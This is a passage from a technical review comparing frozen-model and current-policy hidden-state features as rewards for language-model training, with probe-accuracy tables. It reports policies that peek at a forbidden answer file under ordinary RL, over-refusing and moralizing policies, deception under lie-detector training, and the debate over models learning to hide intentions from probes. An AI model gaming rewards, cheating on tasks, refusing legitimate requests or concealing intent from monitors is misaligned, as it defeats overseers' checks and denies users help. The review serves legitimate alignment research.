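After training, Prasad and colleagues had the policy write 32 interventions for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to help choose one. They did this once with the probes on the policy's own hidden states and once with the probes on the original model's. The first two rows show the percentage of correctly flagged claims for which the chosen intervention succeeded. The third row is for a single intervention with no selection.

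| Source of the probes' features | Corrected | Retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 22.9 | 32.4 | 55.3 |
| Frozen original model | 22.7 | 32.7 | 55.5 |
| None | 16.5 | 35.7 | 52.2 |

Switching the source changed the total by 0.2 points. The paper's main text describes this as a single-seed test, but its full results list three seeds, which agree closely. So a developer can deploy the policy without keeping a second 12-billion-parameter model in memory just for the probes.

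The result doesn't establish Prasad and colleagues' conclusion that the probes rank interventions in the same order whichever model they read. Selection raised the total by only about 3 points over taking one intervention at random, and some of that change must come from the majority vote, which doesn't use the probes. If the policy's states had ruined the probes' rankings, the total would probably have dropped by no more than a few points. Two quite different rankings can also have the same success rate. Comparing the two sets of scores intervention by intervention would have shown whether the rankings agree, as would having both models read the untrained model's interventions, which vary more in quality.

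The monitoring probes provide a second piece of evidence. They read the states of whichever model wrote the answer, and they caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% after it, so drift evidently had little effect on them.

However, the policy hadn't moved far from the original model. Their next-token probabilities on factual claims differed by an average KL divergence of only 0.013 to 0.019 per token, depending on whose answers Prasad and colleagues measured and whether the claims were true. The interventions, which training changed directly, may have moved further. The evidence covers one task, one model and 360 updates with a low learning rate, and Prasad and colleagues call the transfer result "only a first data point".

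The experiment also did not include a run in which the reward probes read the policy's states during training. Reading a frozen copy's states was good enough here, but the experiment does not show whether reading the policy's own states would have failed.

### A reward that rose without better results

Frozen features don't guarantee a useful reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at ICML 2026, reports a negative result from a simulated robot arm controlled by the model Octo-Base. The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features associated with successful attempts. Without changing the model, they then chose, from several candidate movements, the one that scored highest on those features. The chosen movements scored far higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot did not complete more tasks.

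Nobody trained the model in this experiment, so nothing drifted. Selecting for features associated with success still didn't produce success. RLFR's probes had a better starting point because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of verdicts on the same kind of text they would later reward. Text judges also screened out some of the obvious ways to cheat. When the labels don't match the task well, a policy can exploit a frozen reader like any other reward model, as Fel and colleagues' policy did by learning to refuse or moralize.

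### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

RLFR appeared in February 2026 amid an argument about whether anyone should train models on such signals. Some AI safety researchers call this "the most forbidden technique" because developers want to look inside a model for signs of deception or bad intent, and that works only while the model has no incentive to hide them. If training penalizes whatever a probe detects, the model may lose a bad intention, or it may keep the intention in a form the probe misses, leaving developers with the same problem and no way to detect it. A more elaborate method of choosing what to penalize doesn't obviously help, because the training pressure then shifts to whatever the developers don't yet understand.

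Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, accepts part of this. McGrath agrees that naively backpropagating through a probe teaches a model to fool it, and replies that fairly simple changes have prevented this so far. The main example is RLFR, whose frozen reader held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. (The figures above imply about 2 billion tokens of interventions.)

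McGrath considers losing an independent check the more serious concern, and suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while the testing tools can be slow and thorough, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. Goodfire concedes that the approach is still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model. The two sets of tools may also share assumptions about how models represent information, and so miss the same things.

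Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda notes that several safety groups already study how to train with model internals. Nanda is unsure whether doing so on frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it is clearly a mistake not to find out. Some critics reply that they object less to the research than to a company offering the technique to frontier developers.

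The objection is much weaker against a frozen reader than against an attached score. RLFR's reward depends only on the text, so training never directly favors a policy for hiding something internally. This also limits what can be concluded from RLFR. Prasad and colleagues write in a blog post about RLFR that changing behavior proved "far easier than changing representations", but their policy could not have gained reward by changing its representations alone.

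A problem remains if the policy learns to write plausible but false corrections that the probe scores highly on the frozen copy. The same probe will probably score them highly when it reads the policy's states too, because it transfers so well. RLFR uses its reward probes again at deployment to choose among interventions, which is a sensible way to get better answers, but a high score from those probes is no longer independent evidence that a correction is true.

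## What do direct comparisons of the two sources show?

Most studies that take a reward from hidden states take it from one source and don't test the other. R2M, from Huang and colleagues, always reads the policy, while Prasad and colleagues always read a frozen copy during training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write tasks for other models, also uses a frozen copy, so that the reward depends on the task and not on the policy's changing states. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire compared the two sources in two reinforcement-learning experiments. With a detached score, reading the current policy and reading a frozen model gave similar results. Attaching the score also changed the policy's behavior but made the original probe much less accurate.

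### A puzzle with a forbidden answer file

The first experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy reads the numbers from a file, and the prompt gives a range that contains the target. A second file contains the target, but the prompt forbids opening it. The policy can also learn a permitted shortcut by trial and error, which is that the target is always the lowest number in the range.

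A correct solution on attempt n earns

reward = 0.8 + 0.2/n

so the first attempt is worth 1 and the second 0.9. A failure earns zero, and opening the forbidden file costs nothing. With ordinary GRPO, the share of runs in which the policy peeked at the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero.

To discourage peeking, Fel and colleagues subtracted an internal score from the reward. A linear reader scored each token's hidden state at layer 19, and each run received its highest token score. They standardized these scores within each group of 32 runs and subtracted 0.4 times the result. Suppose one run peeks, succeeds at the first attempt and scores one standard deviation above the group's average, while an honest run succeeds at the second attempt and scores one standard deviation below. The peeking run's reward falls from 1 to 0.6 and the honest run's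 rises from 0.9 to 1.3, so training now favors the honest run.

The penalty shrinks when the rewards in a group vary less than they did at the start, and it vanishes when they are all equal. If every run in a group both peeks and succeeds, the group therefore gives no signal against peeking. The penalty has to work before peeking takes over. Every version with a meaningful reader did this, suppressing peeking within about ten updates, while a random direction had no such effect. Discarding the runs that peeked worked in only one of three repetitions.

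The table compares the versions after training on Countdown. Fel and colleagues averaged three runs for each, and the ranges cover several variants.

| Source of the score | Honest solving, Countdown (%) | Honest solving, chess (%) | Original probe's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's states, detached | 96–98 | 48–60 | 87–90 |
| Policy's states, attached | 96–98 | 48–60 | 57 |
| Frozen model, detached | 96–98 | 71 | 87–90 |

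On Countdown itself, the results are too close to the maximum to tell the two sources apart. But they show that a reader fitted to the starting model's states can still work as the policy changes, at least for 150 updates.

### Better chess from the frozen reader, or from a larger one?

The chess column tests whether the policies' habits carried over to a task they hadn't trained on. The policies had to solve 512 easy puzzles, with the best move available in a file they were forbidden to read. Before training, the model read the file in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% without reading it. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it read the file in 99%. Every policy trained with a meaningful internal score read the file in at most 0.4%.

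The policy trained with the frozen reader solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 60% for the best policy scored on its own states, a gap of about 56 puzzles. Almost none of these policies peeked, so the difference reflects how well they played or how persistently they tried, not how honest they were.

The frozen reader's advantage may also have little to do with freezing. Fel and colleagues describe the reader as Qwen3.6-35B, a newer model with almost four times as many parameters as the policy, Qwen3.5-9B, although they call it the "frozen base" when discussing the chess results. If the description is right, the experiment varied the model's version and size as well as whether its features were frozen. A larger model may distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones more precisely, which would give the policy a better reward even if the larger model's weights changed during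 training. Isolating the effect of freezing would have required a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B.

A 35-billion-parameter reader also needs its own forward pass over every run and its own memory, so it lacks the efficiency that usually makes reference-model features attractive.

### The original probe after training

Fel and colleagues measured probe accuracy on a fixed set of texts that the starting model had written. Every tenth update, they ran these texts through the policy and applied the original probe to the new hidden states. Because the texts and the probe stayed the same, any change in accuracy came from the hidden states. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted actions. Chance is 50%.

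The probe began at 98%. By update 150, it had fallen to 57% with an attached score but was still at 87% to 90% with the detached versions, whichever model they read. A probe refitted at each checkpoint reached 97% to 98% in every case, so a developer with labelled examples could still recover the information.

Comparing attached and detached scores on the policy's own states avoids the problem of the larger reader and provides good evidence that attaching the score makes the original probe less accurate. Balanced accuracy can exaggerate the drop in accuracy, though, because it depends on the probe's cut-off. If training lowers all the scores by the same amount, the probe can misclassify many forbidden actions while still ranking them above the permitted ones.

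The probe's fall from 98% to about 90% could have happened without the detached score, because ordinary reinforcement learning also changes the hidden states. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through GRPO with a coding reward that didn't use the probe, and found that a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint raised this only to 0.792. The task and the probed property were different, so the sizes of the two drops aren't comparable.

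The direction that best identified forbidden actions changed in every Countdown run. Its final cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.53 with the attached score and 0.65 to 0.75 in the other runs. The hidden states changed least with the frozen reader and the policy's own detached probe, so on this measure too, which model supplied the features mattered less than whether gradients flowed through the score.

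### Training against harmful answers

In the second experiment, the internal score was the whole reward. Fel and colleagues used two models that answer most harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct, whose developers released it without a moderation mechanism. The other was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which an automated tool had removed the hidden-state direction that leads to refusals.

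They took the data and the main rival method from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, in which Libon and colleagues backpropagate through a probe on the policy's own states. The probe gives each token a score z, which is positive if the token belongs to a harmful answer, and the loss is

max(0, 1 + z)

averaged over tokens. Scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −1.2 have losses of 1.5, 0.6 and 0, so training pushes every token's score down to −1 and then stops. A KL term keeps the policy's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

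Libon and colleagues compared fixed probes with probes refitted after each update. Both kinds read the policy's changing states, and both scores were attached. With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitted probes reduced harmfulness and kept general abilities close to their original level. In a separate experiment, refitted probes raised Qwen3-14B's score for honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

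The attached loss doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and the selected policies responded oddly to harmful requests. They explicitly refused at most 1% of them. When asked how to make a bomb, one policy treated "bomb" as slang for a tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken text. In the honesty experiment, by contrast, answers stayed coherent and on topic.

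Fel and colleagues replaced the attached loss with a detached reward. Their reader is the average hidden state over harmful answers minus the average over safe ones, used as the weights of a linear head. Each token is charged for its own harm score and, at a discount, for the scores of the tokens after it:

cost of token t = z_t + γ z_(t+1) + γ² z_(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.5 and scores of 0, 0 and 2, the three tokens receive penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. The policy therefore learns to avoid both a harmful passage and the words that lead up to it. One run of this method used the current policy's states, and another used those of a frozen copy.

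### Frozen and current-policy readers came out close

Each training run lasted 50 updates. From each method's runs, Fel and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness on the JailbreakBench benchmark, considering only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's utility and answered at least 80% of a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Utility was an average of scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

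The table gives results on prompts not used in the selection. The prefill column shows harmfulness when an attacker begins the model's answer with an agreement to help. The last column shows the original probe's AUC on the trained policy's states.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | With prefill | Safe prompts answered (%) | Utility | Original probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral**, before training | 0.73 | 0.77 | 91 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
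| DPO on text judgments | 0.38 | 0.62 | 91 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Attached probe loss | 0.21 | 0.22 | 91 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Detached reward, current policy | 0.01 | 0.07 | 72 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Detached reward, frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 67 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| **Llama**, before training | 0.72 | 0.76 | 89 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| DPO on text judgments | 0.52 | 0.42 | 90 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Attached probe loss | 0.30 | 0.26 | 86 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
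| Detached reward, current policy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 73 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| Detached reward, frozen copy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 81 | 1.04 | 0.85 |

Comparing the two detached rewards comes closest to changing only the feature source, and their results differ very little. On Mistral, the policy trained with the frozen copy resisted prefills slightly better and answered fewer safe prompts than the one trained with the current-policy reader. On Llama, it answered more safe prompts. With a single run per setting, gaps this small that change sign between models are no reason to prefer either source. The original probe remained equally accurate with both.

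Even this swap changes more than the source of the features, because Fel and colleagues refitted the current-policy reader after every update and never refitted the frozen one. Refitting presumably helped the current-policy reader, but it requires running the labelled answers through the policy again each time. The frozen copy takes almost no extra memory in this set-up, because the policy is the original model plus small LoRA matrices, and switching them off gives the frozen copy.

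On Mistral, the direction separating harmful from safe answers turned by about 50 degrees under the frozen-copy reward, but the original probe still had an AUC of 0.84. With attached scores, the direction turned by up to 62 degrees. A large rotation is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy a fixed probe will lose.

Both detached rewards made the policies refuse more. On the harmless prompts used for selection, the frozen-copy policies refused 14% to 20%, compared with 2% to 10% for the attached loss. On the new harmless prompts in the table, they left a third unanswered on Mistral and a fifth on Llama. Part of their advantage on harmfulness comes from caution that also blocks legitimate requests. The selection rule allowed them to use most or all of the permitted loss.

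### What made the attached loss different

The large gaps in the table are between the detached rewards and the attached probe loss. But these methods also use different readers and different forms of objective, and Fel and colleagues tuned some more thoroughly than others. Two other experiments help explain why the original probe's accuracy fell, and a third helps explain the difference in harmfulness.

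For the first, they used the same kind of probe as a detached reward. The original probe's AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 when gradients passed through the score. Then they added an attached probe loss to a loss that reads the frozen copy and can influence the policy only through the policy's token probabilities. The original probe's AUC was 0.82 without the addition and 0.67 with it on Mistral, and 0.84 without it and 0.74 with it on Llama.

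The gradient through the score best explains the probe's loss of accuracy. Adding a loss also increases the overall pressure on the policy, which could be harmful in itself, but the AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86 when Fel and colleagues varied the strength of the detached frozen-copy reward sixteenfold on Mistral and twelvefold on Llama. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a review on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction between direct pressure on a probe's inputs and the indirect pressure of a policy gradient.

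The evidence on harmfulness is different. Fel and colleagues tried several readers on the frozen copy, all with detached rewards. On JailbreakBench with a prefill, harmfulness with the difference-of-means reader was 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama. With probes, including the kinds that Libon and colleagues use, it was 0.31 to 0.44, worse than the 0.21 for the attached probe loss. Much of the detached reward's advantage in the table therefore seems to come from the difference-of-means reader. However, the settings had been chosen for that reader, and the probes might have done better with settings chosen for them.

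The discount γ also affected harmfulness. When tokens were penalized for harm up to ten tokens later, the typical harmfulness without a prefill was 0.02 to 0.07. With a horizon of 100 tokens, it was 0.09 to 0.19. The original probe's accuracy was the same at every horizon. Fel and colleagues could tune the discount, the reward's strength and the number of answers per prompt, but they varied only the strength of the attached loss. The wider search made them more likely to find an unusually good checkpoint with the reward.

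Finally, the rule for selecting checkpoints affects how effective the attached loss looks. At the strength Libon and colleagues recommend, the loss reduced harmfulness on JailbreakBench to between 0.05 and 0.07 after 50 updates, but the policies then answered only 36% to 52% of the safe prompts. Libon and colleagues' rule has no requirement on safe prompts, so it could accept such a policy. Under Fel and colleagues' stricter rule, no strength of the attached loss brought harmfulness below 0.15.

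The two teams' claims about monitoring are compatible. Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes after training and obtained AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. Fel and colleagues also fitted new probes, which reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.86. After training with an attached score, a new probe could still detect harmfulness but the old one could not. A developer who keeps using the old probe needs to test it again on labelled examples.

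### Longer training spoiled the answers

Fifty updates is a short run. Fel and colleagues continued training with the frozen-copy reward for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The training looked completely successful on two measures. Harmfulness on JailbreakBench stayed at 0.01, and the original probe's AUC was still 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama.

The answers had become useless. Both policies responded to harmful requests with the moral lectures and repeated refusals described earlier, continuing until they reached the 256-token limit. They answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts. The policies earned reward only for low harm scores, so another part of the objective would have to set a minimum for useful answers or limit length.

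The attached loss also ruined the text in long runs, reducing some answers to fragments of words. On Mistral, the loss lowered the original probe's AUC to 0.30 after 400 updates, so the probe scored the harmful answer in a pair lower than the safe one 70% of the time. A new probe still reached an AUC of at least 0.83.

These long runs compared the frozen copy with the attached loss. They didn't include a detached reward on the current policy's states, so the close match between the two sources is established only for 50 updates. A difference between them would be most likely to appear in a long run, because feature drift has more time to build up.

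### Preference training

Preference-based experiments give weaker evidence. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested two methods on Gemma 3 1B, a small model without alignment training. Both methods use linear probes on a response's average hidden state at layer 20 to predict whether the response is toxic.

In the first method, the original model writes five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe reads that model's hidden states and labels the least toxic response as chosen and the most toxic as rejected. The policy then trains on these pairs with DPO. The probe labels all the pairs before training begins, so the features are frozen and no gradient passes through the score. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also labelled pairs with a separate text classifier.

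The second method uses supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments and adds the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. The probe reads the policy's current states, and gradients pass through it. The method is meant for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered data without picking up its tone.

| Training | Toxic responses (%) | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
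| DPO, text classifier's labels | 11 | | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe's labels | 14 | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes' labels | 15 | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one attached probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten attached probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time. DPO lowered that rate, while fine-tuning on toxic comments raised it, with or without a penalty. These figures are weak evidence about which source of features is better, because DPO trains the model to prefer milder responses while the fine-tuning trains it to imitate toxic ones.

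The probe results show effects in the same direction as those of Fel and colleagues, but much smaller. An attached penalty lowered the AUC of the single training probe from 0.974 to 0.942, whereas the AUC was 0.977 after probe-labelled DPO. In the single-probe run, new probes recovered the lost AUC. The penalty also changed behavior by only 3 percentage points, so it probably put less pressure on the hidden states than the harmfulness experiment did.

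Noise could explain much of this. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. In their appendix, another run of the ten-probe penalty with the same settings gave 37% instead of 35%, and fine-tuning without a penalty gave 40% instead of 38%. These differences are almost as large as the effect of the penalty.

The most surprising result is that after DPO with the text classifier, even new probes reached only 0.770. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. A simpler possible explanation is that the policy trained with the text classifier produced the fewest toxic responses, which left fewer and perhaps milder examples for fitting and testing probes. Wehner and Fritz seem to have tested each policy on its own responses. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by running the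 same texts through every checkpoint.

An attached score can also do little damage in preference training. Fel and colleagues used DPO to train OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's preference data makes it more likely to give in when a user disputes a correct answer. The researchers added a penalty on how strongly the model's preference between two responses depended on a direction for this sycophancy in the policy's own states. Gradients passed through the penalty, and the researchers refitted the direction every ten updates. Sycophancy stayed near its starting level, and the model kept the other gains from DPO. The original direction's AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931. The penalty targets the model's use of the information rather than the probe's score, which may be why the original direction held up better.

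Frozen features don't guarantee a good outcome in preference training either. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) labelled responses with a detector that read the original model's hidden states. Training with DPO gave deception rates below 25% at realistic detection rates, but training with GRPO sometimes gave rates above 85%.

### Swapping the source after training

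Some studies swap the source only when they examine a finished policy, as Prasad and colleagues did in their transfer test. *EDIT* (2026), which trains a model to grade exam answers, includes a similar test. Its reward comes from a frozen copy, which estimates the probability of each possible mark at every step of the policy's reasoning. After training, the experimenters made the same estimates with the policy itself on 200 biology answers. The average KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities was only 0.026, and it didn't grow over the course of the reasoning. For a policy trained with ordinary GRPO, the divergence was about twice as large and increased in later steps.

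The frozen copy's estimates were therefore a good stand-in for the policy's own on that task. But the experimenters did not train a second policy on its own estimates, so the agreement doesn't show whether a reward computed from the policy's own estimates would have worked as well.

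## Can frozen features stay useful as the policy moves away from the reference model?

Frozen features can stay useful for a long time, because developers can refit a small head with little compute when the policy starts to write new kinds of answers. Refitting usually needs fresh labels, and it fails if the frozen backbone doesn't compute the information that separates good new answers from bad ones. The evidence that fresh labels help is good, but most of it comes from reward models that train the backbone as well as the head.

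### An outdated head or missing information

A head is reliable on feature differences like those in its training pairs but has to extrapolate on others. In the earlier example with accuracy and padding as features, every pair difference was (1, −1), so the weights (1.2, 0) fit the pairs well even though they ignore padding. Suppose people dislike padding, and the policy begins to write answers that differ only in padding. The pair differences are now (0, −1), and the head scores every pair as a tie. A few labels on these pairs would correct the head by pushing its second weight below zero. The features wouldn't need to change, because they already record padding.

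Suppose the policy learns to write long proofs, some of which contain an error that the frozen backbone's features don't capture. If a valid proof and a flawed one have the same features, their feature difference is zero, so any linear head gives each proof a 50% chance of being preferred. More labels can't change this. The developer needs different features, which could come from another layer, a newer copy of the policy, or a backbone trained for the task.

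Real pair differences are seldom exactly zero, so developers have to test which problem they have. They can label pairs of the policy's current answers, refit the head on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. If accuracy recovers, the head was outdated. If it stays low but training the backbone on the same pairs works much better, the frozen features lacked the information or held it in a form the head couldn't use.

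### Refitting the head while the features stay fixed

To refit a head, developers collect labels for the policy's recent answers, add them to the old pairs and train the head again. The frozen backbone already processed those answers when scoring them, so if the developers stored the features, labels account for almost all of the cost.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) isolates the effect of an outdated head. The features are eight properties of a response, including length, topics, and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They are not hidden states, but they stay fixed as a frozen model's features do. The head has 44 weights (for the eight features, their squares and their 28 pairwise products) and a constant. It learns to tell 4,000 GPT-5.1 answers from the policy's own, and the policy earns more reward when its answers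 are more like GPT-5.1's.

In one version, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the head once and froze it. In the other, they kept refitting it on the original data and recent policy answers, weighted equally. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the original Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, excluding ties.

| Starting policy | Features | Frozen head (%) | Refitted head (%) |
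|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the GPT-5.1 answers | All eight | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the GPT-5.1 answers | Without length | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| Original model | All eight | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Original model | Without length | 83.2 | 84.6 |

The fine-tuned policy won 79.0% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, so training against the frozen head made it much worse. That head gave longer answers higher scores, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. With refitting, the average stayed near 648 tokens. By the end of training, the frozen head scored the policy's answers above GPT-5.1's about 92% of the time.

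Removing length from the features worked almost as well as refitting, but the experimenters could do this only because the features had names and they could see which one the policy was exploiting. A hidden state contains thousands of unnamed numbers, so refitting is more practical there. The experiment also needed no annotators, since the head only had to separate GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's, whereas a head for human preferences needs someone to compare the new answers.

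R2M, which also draws on the policy's own states, updates only the head. Huang and colleagues justify this by citing earlier findings that retraining just the last layer on a small dataset can make a network more robust. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy writes critiques and a reward model scores them. At each iteration, the reward model trains on the current policy's critiques of human-labelled examples before scoring the rest, so its scores don't lag an update behind the policy.

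### How often to collect labels, and on which answers

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested schedules over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the trained reward models had 70 million.

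After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive, and the first three rounds had brought most of the improvement. Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample of fixed size. This may simply reflect the amount of data, since the pooled set had four times as many pairs by the last round.

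Pooling data across rounds takes a lot of compute when developers retrain the whole reward model after each round, because four rounds require processing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds' worth of data. If developers freeze the backbone and store its features, it processes only four rounds' worth.

The choice of answers to compare also affects how informative a label is. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows in a simplified model that always comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed reference model can be very inefficient. Suppose the reference model's usual answer has a true reward of 0, and the policy is choosing between answers with true rewards of 8 and 10. Each beats the reference answer more than 99.9% of the time, so these comparisons are almost useless for telling which is better. In a direct comparison,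 the better answer wins 88% of the time. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the comparison answers improve along with the policy.

### Advancing the reference model

If the original reference model represents the policy's new answers poorly, developers can replace it with a copy of the current policy. They then run all the labelled pairs through the copy, refit the head on the resulting hidden states, and keep the copy and the head fixed until the next replacement. The features don't drift between replacements, but scores from before a replacement aren't comparable with scores from after it.

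In the earlier example with 40,000 pairs, recomputing the features every 400 steps would add roughly 8% to the computation. A new reference model can supply information missing from the old features. The old labels remain valid because the texts haven't changed, but they cover only the old kinds of answers, so an outdated head still needs new labels.

Recent research on "reference resets" supports only part of this procedure, because it updates the reference used to train the policy, not the features that a reward head reads. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues that with a fixed reference, a strong penalty limits how much the policy can improve, while a weak one lets it lose good answers the original model could produce. In its analysis, regular resets avoid both outcomes if the training between resets solves each round's optimization problem accurately enough.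 In experiments on reasoning, *ARMOR* (2026) reached higher peak performance when it reset its reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps than when it never did.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question here because they kept the reward model fixed and measured its errors on the current policy's answers. They trained four policies to summarize Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a larger reward model. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two other policies gained 8 and 16 points, and the fourth stayed at about 82%.

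A reset also weakens the total KL penalty. If each round reaches its optimal policy, two rounds multiply the original model's probabilities by e^(r/β) twice, which has the same effect as one round with half the penalty. But Ackermann and colleagues found that no fixed penalty did as well as resets. They attribute the difference to what happened in each round after the reward stopped rising: the policy settled into a region where small changes to its weights barely affected the reward, and the reward model's errors on its answers fell. So an unchanged reward model can become more accurate on the policy's answers if training moves the policy toward answers that the reward model scores accurately.

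Resets didn't always help. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 52.8% to 49.2%, while directly penalizing large gradients raised it to 59.2%. Resets also require many more training steps.

Resetting the reference model to the current policy is risky if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, because the new reference will then have the same flaws. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous policy, overoptimized policies rarely recovered, even with a newly trained reward model. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. Their KL penalty was very weak, which probably made the damage worse, but a developer should still check the policy's answers before making it the new reference.

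Chu compared a reward-shaping head on a permanently frozen model with one on the evolving policy. The final AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 90.8% with the frozen model and 87.1% with the evolving policy. Chu did not test updating the frozen model occasionally, so it's unclear whether that would combine the advantages of both.

### Training a separate backbone on fresh labels

A remedy that takes more compute is to keep training a separate reward model, including its backbone, while the policy learns. The main evidence for it comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which trained a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters. The reward model began with a copy of the same network. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the annotators.

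They compared four procedures:

- **Offline.** The original policy writes all the answers. The simulator labels them, the reward model trains on the labels, and then the policy trains against the finished reward model.
- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, a new reward model trains on all the labels so far, and a new policy trains from the original starting point. This policy writes the next answers.
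- **Online.** The reward model and the policy both update after every batch. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them at random.
- **Online with chosen comparisons.** An ensemble of 100 small heads predicts which answer will win, and the simulator compares the two answers on which the heads disagree most.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the version with chosen comparisons matched what offline training achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion, but this projection extends the fitted curves far beyond their data.

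The tenfold saving measures the combined effect of fresh labels and several other changes. The best procedure also updated its models in small steps, trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and chose what to label. It added a small constant, called an "affirmative nudge", to every reward signal. If the reward model gives the better answer a 70% chance of winning, the policy normally receives +0.2 for that answer and −0.2 for the other. A nudge of 0.05 makes these +0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, online training improved at first and then collapsed.

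Comparing the periodic and offline versions gives a better estimate of what fresh labels contribute, because their training methods are nearly the same. The periodic version did much better. Like the recipe that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, it pools all the labels and restarts the policy each round. Reaching 200,000 labels takes about eight rounds, but because the reward models train on the pooled labels each round, they process roughly 36 rounds' worth of data instead of eight. Online training avoids that repetition, but to reach 20,000 labels, annotators would have to label about 310 batches in turn, with training paused for each one.

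The simulator both labelled the answers and judged the final policies, so the results don't show how well the method works with real people, whose judgments are less consistent. The experiments also didn't include a version with a frozen backbone, so we don't know how much of the gain would have come from refitting only a head. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, heads on frozen Gemini Nano features stopped improving as labels accumulated, but the policy in that study never changed.

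### Flagging answers that lie far from familiar ones

The precaution that takes the least effort is to detect unfamiliar answers and give their scores less weight, stop training or send them to annotators. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model called InfoRM for this purpose. It compresses the backbone's hidden state into 128 or 256 numbers before a small network computes the score. Training adds noise to these numbers and penalizes the information they carry about the text, so the reward model tends to keep only what helps predict preferences. The backbone is trained with the rest of the reward model, then stays fixed while the policy learns.

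Miao and colleagues measure how far an answer's compressed features s lie from those of answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning:

distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ is the average of the earlier answers' features and Σ is their covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, an answer 2 above average on only the first has a distance of 1, while an answer 2 above average on only the second has a distance of 4.

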